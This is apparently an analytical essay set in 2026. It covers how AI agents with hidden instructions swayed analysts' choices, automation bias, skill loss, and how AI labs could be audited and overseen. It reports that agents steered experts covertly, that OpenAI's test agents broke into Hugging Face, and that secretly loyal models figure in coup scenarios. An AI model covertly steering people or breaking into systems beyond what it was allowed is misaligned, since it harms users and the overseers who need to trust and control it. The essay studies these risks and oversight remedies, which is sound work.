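When analysts stated a preference before the agent did and the agent then argued for the other option, they switched 60% of the time. They switched 6% of the time when the agent agreed with them, so few of the switches after a disagreement would have happened anyway. These percentages rest on a small number of cases. KIberblick reports that the agent spoke first on 77% of the 200 decisions, which leaves about 46, and the agent would have opposed the analyst on roughly half of those.

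On most decisions, then, the agent didn't have to change anyone's mind, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of decisions, the analyst didn't take a position or ask about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered reasons why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but the reasons they gave often came from the agent. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About 52% of those who answered the closing survey rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident as the others.

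TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* defends the analysts by pointing out that someone can accept a good argument without having stopped thinking. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, most of them would have defended the other option if the coin had landed differently. This needn't be a mistake when both options are defensible, but it means that an expert's signature on the analysis is weak evidence of what that expert would have decided alone.

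### From method to recommendation

The agents had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. With about 25 analysts in each group, this 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The paper's main analysis estimates the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid notes that this was a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

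By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a target to compare it with, a 3 to 4% rise in productivity, so the agent had less room to argue. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. If one combination of methods puts the effect at 5% and another puts it at 2%, an agent that influences the choice of methods can change the recommendation with little need to argue for it directly.

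An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance supports this. Using only the four coin flips for method, they could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is uncertain because there were fewer than 50 recommendations to predict.

### A stronger lean than usual, and fewer mistakes

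The researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong enough to measure. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or say that the choice makes little difference. The experiment also had only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts were new to farming and might have resisted more on a subject they had studied for years. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, but this is a smaller concern because an effect of 72 points doesn't depend on fine details of the analysis.

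A human colleague who argued confidently for one method might have had just as much influence. The experiment compared AI agents with opposite leans, so it can't show whether people defer more to AI than to each other. It gives clearer evidence of how much they defer, which matters more if AI agents become the colleagues everybody consults first.

Working with an agent also seemed to have benefits. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that of another 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, six made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. They were less experienced on average and had chosen their own group, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors, though it is quite plausible that it did. A manager who cared only about avoiding serious errors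 might reasonably want every analyst to use one.

### Pilots and radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't warn them. Psychologists first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits.

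In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students and airline pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that holding people accountable makes them careful. An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000 is better evidence, because they made some students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Those students showed less automation bias than others.

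The fuller report on the pilots, from 1998, gives an earlier result similar to the farm study's. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. These pilots had acted on the warning and then sincerely remembered the kind of evidence a good pilot would have wanted.

Accountability may be less useful for the choices in the farm study. A pilot can discover that a fire warning is false by checking the other instruments. The case for yield per hectare is sound, so an analyst who checks it will find nothing wrong. People who expect questions may also just prepare a better justification, which the agent has already written for the analyst.

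Skill doesn't always protect people either. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. They measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers detected.

| Readers | Cancers | Change in sensitivity with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled | 45 easier ones | +1.6 percentage points |
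| 6 most skilled | 15 harder ones | −14.5 percentage points |

The software had often missed the harder cancers, and skilled readers may have been reassured when it marked nothing. In total, though, the table implies about 32 more correct readings among the easier cancers (44 × 45 × 0.016) and about 13 fewer among the harder ones (6 × 15 × 0.145). So a hospital could see a small average improvement and not notice that its best readers had got worse at the cases where it most needed them.

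The size of the decline among skilled readers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Povyakalo and colleagues also set the group boundaries after looking at the data, and if some of the top six had scored well partly by luck, their scores would have fallen a little anyway. The software was far cruder than today's, so the result is better evidence of how aids can mislead experts than of how often they do so now.

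The Transmitter mentions this study alongside an older one in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The asking price swayed the agents' valuations as much as it swayed students'. The students admitted its influence, but the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

Other evidence is more favourable to experts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment with 240 people on AI investment advice. In an exploratory analysis, self-described advanced or expert investors moved less towards the AI's view than others did. This is compatible with the farm study, because someone can resist more than a beginner and still follow the agent most of the time. It also fits the finding that people who know their subject get better work out of Claude Code, since they can catch plain mistakes even if they accept its opinion on questions with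 no right answer.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An analyst who could have done the work alone can at least reconsider a choice later. Bainbridge warned that operators lose this ability when they don't practice. Two recent studies, one of people still learning a skill and one of people who already had it, offer evidence on whether the same is happening with AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who also worked on the farm study, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. They gave an AI assistant to half of the programmers, chosen at random. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due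 to chance.

How much the programmers learned seems to have depended on how they used the assistant. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that about 20% of the AI group used it only to generate code. They were faster than the programmers without AI but learned the least. Some others spent up to 30% of the available time writing to the assistant, which helps explain why the group as a whole saved so little time. Programmers who asked for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions, scored about as well as those without AI.

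The programmers chose how they worked, and 20% of 26 people is about five. Those who asked good questions may simply have been more curious. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we can't tell from it what either group would remember a month later, or whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice. The assistant was a chatbot that answered questions, and an agent that does the whole task gives a beginner even fewer chances to learn.

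In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors already had the skill, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked at how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

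| Period | AI in use during the examination? | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using the AI, their detection rate without it was six percentage points lower than before. The researchers suggest that regular use had made them less attentive or less practised. If so, this happened within months to doctors who had each done thousands of examinations.

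Lost skill is not the only possible explanation. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI or not, so the patients may have differed. The doctors also performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The last row of the table makes such other explanations more likely, because even with AI the doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived. Unless the AI itself was harmful, something besides lost skill must have changed. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months and then tested everyone without it could separate these explanations.

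Together the studies give reasonable evidence that beginners learn less when AI does their work, and weaker evidence that experts lose skill. The finding about beginners may matter more in the long run, because today's analysts learned their methods before AI agents existed, while their successors may first encounter a method like difference-in-differences when an agent recommends it.

### One lean in many offices

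In the farm study, a coin flip determined each agent's preferences, so the agents pulled different analysts in different directions. Agents outside the laboratory may pull analysts in the same direction. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an agent with no assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If that agent advised 100 teams, it could nudge nearly all of them toward the same options.

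Readers who didn't know about this would take the teams' agreement as strong evidence. How strong it really is depends on how much one analyst's choice reveals about another's. If the agent's lean could equally well have gone either way, and it changes the share choosing an option by a gap *g*, the correlation between two analysts' choices is ρ = g². The choices of *n* such analysts then carry about as much independent information as those of

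n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

analysts who worked without it.

| Gap that the agent causes | 10 analysts are worth | 100 analysts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 30 points | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| 50 points | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 72 points, as in the experiment | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If an AI agent influenced analysts as strongly as in the experiment, any number of them would count as fewer than two independent analysts. An ordinary agent probably has a weaker lean, but even a gap of 30 points would make 100 teams count as about ten independent ones. This resembles Goldman's problem of the second expert who follows the first, except that here both experts follow the AI agent and may not know it.

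*Doing more but learning less* (2024) quotes Messeri and Crockett's phrase "monocultures of knowing", which describes a science that drifts towards whatever suits its tools. In a post on its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic expresses a similar worry that AI's own analytical choices could influence how we understand the economy and society.

Some uniformity could be useful, because analysts often reach different answers from the same data for no good reason, and a shared default would make their results easier to compare. But the errors of independent analysts partly cancel out when they go in different directions, and this benefit is lost if all the analysts take the same questionable step.

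This can happen without anyone planning it. An AI laboratory trains a model that tends to recommend certain methods, and thousands of experts sign reports shaped by that tendency. This is close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A company could also do this on purpose. The agents in the farm study needed only hidden instructions, and they did not lie or falsify data. A laboratory could use the same approach to favour the AI safety testing method that makes its own models look best. Every analyst could sincerely defend the method, and a reviewer who looked only for errors would find none. This would be much milder than the secret loyalties in the coup scenarios but far easier to arrange, and no employee would have to break the law.

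Outsiders can partly protect themselves by giving the agent the same open-ended problem hundreds of times and recording which side it takes, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their agent. They can also compare models from different companies. These checks work only if the laboratories let outsiders test the version customers use and somebody thinks of the right problems.

### Ways to keep a judgement independent

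Journals increasingly ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Turner doubts that such statements are complete, because people are poor judges of how much the AI influenced them. An analyst who honestly reports using Claude Code "for coding" may also have adopted a method it suggested.

The most common suggestion is that experts write down their own view before they ask the AI. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think first, including having them decide before they saw the AI's advice. As a group, these methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice than simply showing them an explanation did, but participants disliked the methods that helped most.

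The farm study suggests that the benefit may be modest when there is no wrong answer. If analysts with a stated view met opposing and agreeing agents equally often, they ended up on the agent's side 77% of the time, the average of 60% and 94%. Since the overall rate was 86%, the rate on the remaining decisions would then be about 89%. The analysts who spoke first probably had the strongest opinions, so some of this difference may not come from speaking first. A written record would still be valuable because a reviewer could see that the analyst had planned to use one measure, changed to the other after talking to an agent, and gave a reason that the agent had supplied.

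Experts should probably keep that record away from the agent. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked three commercial AI agents to judge whether a signal could help investors time the market. The researchers kept the data the same but varied one sentence about what to expect. Claude Opus reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time when the sentence was sceptical, 61% when it was optimistic and 46% without it. The other two agents shifted even more. If a scientist tells the agent what she thinks, its answer may therefore repeat her opinion rather than give her an independent one.

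An expert can safely be more precise about the question. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed data in which an exposure was harmful. When the instructions called the exposure a vaccine, GLM-5.2 concluded that it was harmful in only 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the instructions also asked for the total effect, and to 46% when they also explained which measurements were taken after the exposure. Someone has to understand the analysis to give such instructions, so this remedy favours experts who have kept their skills.

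Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Neither suggestion would be hard to test. For example, researchers could repeat the farm study with a third group whose agents argued both sides, and see whether the 72-point gap shrank. Financial incentives for accuracy may not help much. TecnoAndroid describes a separate project by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, with 3,132 participants, in which AI gave deliberately wrong hints on hard questions. People stopped saying "I don't know", and accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

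It may be easier to make the choice of analysis matter less than to make the expert more independent. Four choices with two options each allow 2⁴ = 16 analyses of the farm programme, and an agent could run all of them in minutes. If 15 put the effect above the target, the cooperative can extend the programme without settling which measure is best. If only eight do, it learns that the data don't settle whether the effect is above the target. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that an analysis can use standard methods and reproducible code and still be unusual among all those that someone could have reported. Readers can see this by comparing all 16 analyses, but not from a single report.

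The number of analyses doubles with every further choice, so 20 choices would allow more than a million. A person must also decide which options are defensible enough to include, and an agent that drew up the list could leave out the inconvenient ones. An institution that relies on a particular judgement could instead pay a second analyst to do the work without AI. That is slow and expensive, and it will be possible only while some analysts still know how to work without AI.

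## Whether AI laboratories understand and answer for their own automated research

An organisation that doubts an AI-assisted analysis can hire a second analyst to redo it, but almost nobody outside an AI laboratory could redo the experiments behind its next model. Those experiments affect who holds power more than most science does, because whoever directs them decides what later AI systems can do, how they behave and whom they obey. A laboratory that speeds up these experiments can also pull further ahead of its rivals.

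### Research that outsiders rarely see

When OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, mathematicians anywhere could look for mistakes. Laboratories have good commercial reasons not to publish changes to their training recipes, but a mistake in such a change can end up in every copy of the finished model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these flaws are expensive to fix, because the laboratory has to retrain the model, and that testers may never detect them. The secret loyalties in Forethought's coup scenarios would also enter the model during training.

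Laboratories also use their best models internally before anyone else can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, are among the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model don't cover this internal use, which can still harm outsiders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

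### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase), up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't show who was in charge of the work. Merged code counts as 100% AI-written whether an engineer spent a morning working out exactly what the program must do before having Claude write it, or typed one vague sentence and never looked at the result.

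In September Anthropic published another measure, based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude leads when it does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, and a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can meet this definition without understanding what Claude did. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

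The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

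Interventions are a better sign of oversight than lines of code, because somebody has to notice a problem before stepping in. But a researcher who intervenes may have read the code, or may only have seen that the result looked wrong. If interventions become rarer, either the AI has improved or people are paying less attention.

The best evidence from later in the year is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The 26% from August may therefore be out of date by December, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that people were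 no longer involved.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering informal polls. In a May post on staff surveys, METR (2026) had cited a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. A separate May review by METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, which had counted one missing answer as negative.

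Large gains for individuals can nonetheless fit with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k],

a rule known as Amdahl's law. If AI does 52% of the work 12 times as fast, the laboratory as a whole becomes about 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2.1, because the other 48% would take as long as ever.

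### People who no longer read the code

Part of that remaining work is reading what AI has written. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company mentioned Amdahl's law. If the laboratory in the example halved the work that AI hadn't sped up, from 48% to 24% of the original total, it would work about 3.5 times as fast as it did without AI. Faster AI alone couldn't achieve that, so a laboratory in a hurry has a strong reason to review less.

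Some researchers at AI laboratories say they are already losing track of the work their models do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. Selsam's colleague, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the model Astra to read another's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

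Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described companies' adoption of AI as a series of steps, and in July he placed Anthropic on the third. At that step, people look at an agent's work mainly when something seems wrong. At the fourth step, which he said Anthropic was moving towards, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them.

These few remarks may not be representative, and people who post about their work may exaggerate how much it has changed. There is also good evidence that people still direct and correct AI at both companies. OpenAI's researchers often intervene, and review has become a constraint at Anthropic, which means people there are still doing it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most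 important contributions to model training on its own.

These observations are compatible because a person can direct an agent and reject bad results without knowing how it produced them. The users in *Looks Fine to Me* worked this way. Researchers may still decide what to try and judge whether it succeeded while understanding less and less of the work in between.

### What public code reviews can show

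Outsiders can't see how carefully a laboratory's staff read code. The closest substitute is a study by Bodkin and colleagues, who found that comments on public code had become sparser. They studied 2,135 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They ignored anything that happened more than eight weeks after a developer submitted a change, so that older changes didn't have longer to attract comments.

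They counted only comments on specific lines, in changes that someone other than the author had reviewed. The rate fell from about 4 comments per 1,000 lines to 1.8, or 1.4 on changes with traces of AI.

The least reviewed code came from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, probably with automated tools. Their share of all merged changes grew from under 5% to about 15%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by spring 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share fell only to about 40%.

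Comments per line can fall even if reviewers are just as careful. A reviewer who makes two comments on a 500-line change leaves 4 per 1,000 lines. If AI writes the same change in 1,000 lines and she makes the same two comments, her rate drops to 2. Some reviewers may also discuss code in meetings instead of writing comments. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers understand the code either, because they can comment on a variable's name without knowing what the program does.

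The comparison between code with and without AI is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace. Only 17% of changes carried traces of AI by the end, but regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted more than twice as much code as in 2024, so many of them had probably used it.

The data make it likely that reviewers' attention hasn't kept up with the amount of code, at least in public projects. They are much weaker evidence about what people at OpenAI or Anthropic understand, and the obvious way to find that out is to ask those people questions.

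### An oral examination for researchers

In a comprehension audit, the auditors choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes a laboratory's products or beliefs, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

Auditors can choose contributions because they are important, because reviewers seem to have paid them little attention, or at random. They study the code, plans and results before telling the team about the audit. They then call a meeting at short notice and can insist that particular people attend. If the evidence of understanding is good or the risk is low, they can skip the meeting and write a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random.

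The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They have to say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors need to understand the work well enough to follow up on unexpected answers without relying on AI for their judgement.

The questions fall into three tiers, because nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do.

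| What the auditors ask about | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the research | Deep: somebody can answer any question in detail |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Familiarity: somebody knows the results and has considered them carefully |
| The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Limited: no more than the industry as a whole understands |

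Someone on the team must be able to explain each important part, but it doesn't have to be the same person for every part. If the only person who understood an important system leaves, whoever takes over should have about two months to learn it.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. A team that fails has to stop developing the contribution, and the laboratory can't release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. A team that misses the meeting faces the same restrictions as one that failed, until the meeting takes place.

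Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model, scores them on accuracy, reliability and safety, and passes the best to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that a version whose training stops early drops out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead replaces any missing score with the median score of the completed versions, so a version that never took the safety test could still win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails even though another person had reviewed every change to the code.

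In the second case, an engineer can't explain why a test score moved by six points between runs. The engineer repeated the test, recorded the cause as unresolved and knows roughly which questions the record doesn't settle. The team passes, although the auditors criticise its reasoning. A pass therefore means that people know what they did, but their conclusions may still be wrong. A laboratory would still need ordinary scientific review to find mistakes that its researchers miss in work they understand.

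### How many audits are enough

Auditors who choose contributions at random can use the formula for checking a sample of results. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, each audit ends in a pass with probability 1 − p, so *n* audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make this at least 99%, the auditors need

n ≥ log 0.01 / log (1 − p).

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, perhaps because some teams give convincing answers, *p* in the formula becomes 0.6*p*. The table also shows the estimated auditors' time for the smaller number of audits, at about 45 hours per audit, calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' plan for a pilot.

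| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 99% chance of finding one | Audits if auditors miss 40% of failures | Auditors' time for the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 29 | 800 hours |
| 10% | 44 | 75 | 2,000 hours |
| 5% | 90 | 152 | 4,100 hours |
| 1% | 459 | 766 | 21,000 hours |

When failures are rare, random audits therefore take too much time, and auditors would do better to look for warning signs.

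A laboratory can also pass a run of audits even when many of its contributions would fail. If 16% would fail, 17 random audits would still all pass about 5% of the time. Failures may also be concentrated in a few teams. If a single team never reads its agents' work, auditors will miss the problem unless they happen to pick that team, so they should sample from every part of the laboratory.

### Cost, cramming and competition

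The pilot would take two auditors about three months and cover 22 audits. Four staff members would attend each 90-minute meeting, which comes to 22 × 4 × 1.5 = 132 hours. Reading and responding to reports would bring the total to about 150 hours, which is very little for a company with thousands of employees.

The audit's main drawback is the delay it would cause beyond the meetings themselves. Researchers would have to spend time understanding work they could otherwise have approved and forgotten, and a failed audit could hold up a valuable release. This delay is hard to avoid, because the audit is meant to slow people down enough to understand their work.

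Teams might cram for an audit by having an AI assistant explain months of work in an evening and suggest likely questions. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make this harder, and auditors could look for records showing that somebody understood the work when they approved it. Cramming does some good, because somebody then understands the sampled contribution. But the sample would no longer be representative, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that the laboratory also understands the hundreds of contributions for which nobody crammed.

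Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a pilot finds few gaps, nobody will know whether the staff understand their work or the audit is too easy. Researchers could test this by having auditors question people who built a system and people who had only studied it with an AI for one evening, without telling the auditors who was in which group. If the auditors couldn't tell them apart, the audit would need to change.

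Competition may be a harder problem, because a laboratory that stops a release while its rivals continue has a strong incentive to choose lenient auditors or soften the rules. In the latest version of its safety policy, Anthropic has already abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes in criticisms included in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin adds that a separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside the policy has no binding rules on internal use.

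Suitable auditors are also scarce. They need to understand advanced AI research as well as the people they question do, and anyone who does could earn far more at a laboratory. If each auditor works about 500 hours a quarter, 90 audits at a single company would occupy eight of them full-time. The firms that employ auditors have only a handful of potential clients, and most depend on those clients for access. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. An auditor appointed by a government and funded by a levy on all laboratories would have less to lose by failing one of them.

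### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Auditors could not do any of this from outside. On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he leads, to letting independent evaluators work there with access much like an employee's, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same".

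On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study awaits agreement |
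| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see more than most outsiders have. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's list of what they can access includes source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and conversations with the people responsible. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it can verify the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can at least tell readers about the refusal.

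Zvi welcomes the agreements but doesn't think they keep Altman's promise. The assessors stay for weeks or months, can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and can talk only to some of the staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired consider the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. According to Zvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the researchers improperly shared information while collaborating with outsiders. Employees who know this may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

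Anthropic had let METR look deeply into its research, but McCandlish says this work began well before the pledge and is separate from it. He also defends the heavy redactions to METR's report, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to speed up. That may well be right, but the redactions leave readers trusting METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, much as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert.

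Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has reached its own limits. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once its models reach certain thresholds, one of which concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says that Anthropic seems to have already crossed that threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. An embedded evaluator could publicly disagree with that analysis, but could not make Anthropic act on the disagreement.

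Neither company promised to let evaluators test whether its staff understand their research. An evaluator who already has an employee's access would be well placed to run such tests, but both companies would have to agree to them.

### What the law can compel

OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

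Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) requires audits of AI developers. Because this is a legal duty, a laboratory can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient, as it could a pledge. But auditors can check documents and procedures thoroughly without asking how any experiment works. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the Act, know of no published scheme for the most advanced AI that makes continued development depend on staff showing that they understand it. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it doesn't include this requirement either.

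California's auditor registry can help people find out who offers audits and hold bad auditors to account, which would be useful in such a small market. By itself, it doesn't require laboratories to give any of them access.

Congress could override state laws. Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would replace significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since opposed broad federal override and proposed five elements as a minimum for any AI law.

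The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

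The Act counts systems as high-risk if they perform tasks such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Building new AI models isn't on the list, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Article 14 could therefore require a bank to employ someone who understands its lending software, but not an AI laboratory to do the same for its training experiments.

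Courts have stronger powers to obtain evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which none of OpenAI's four assessors can do. Jeffrey Wigand's deposition put a tobacco company's secrets on record in the same way. But a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong, and employees can't explain the automated research if they never understood it themselves.

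Governments sometimes require people to prove their understanding in advance. In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor needs a licence, and must pass a written examination and a practical test to get one. A legislature could require something similar of the people who approve an AI laboratory's research. But engineers understand reactors well enough to know what an operator should be able to answer, whereas Bodkin and colleagues still consider their own grading rules immature.

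## Who has access to the most capable research systems

Requiring researchers to understand their AI systems doesn't help people who can't use those systems. In 2026, several of the strongest models were available only to the companies that built them and to customers those companies chose. Forethought worries that exclusive access could lead to coups. It also affects smaller matters, such as who solves a famous problem first and who can fix their software before an attacker finds the flaw.

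### Three models that most people could not fully use

OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and had been in training since August 28. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, so it already had a better model when the first customers received Astra. Holding back a model that is still in training is reasonable on safety grounds, because its testing is unfinished, and other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI said it was concentrating on understanding the new model. In the meantime, the company could use the model on any problem it chose, including developing its successor.

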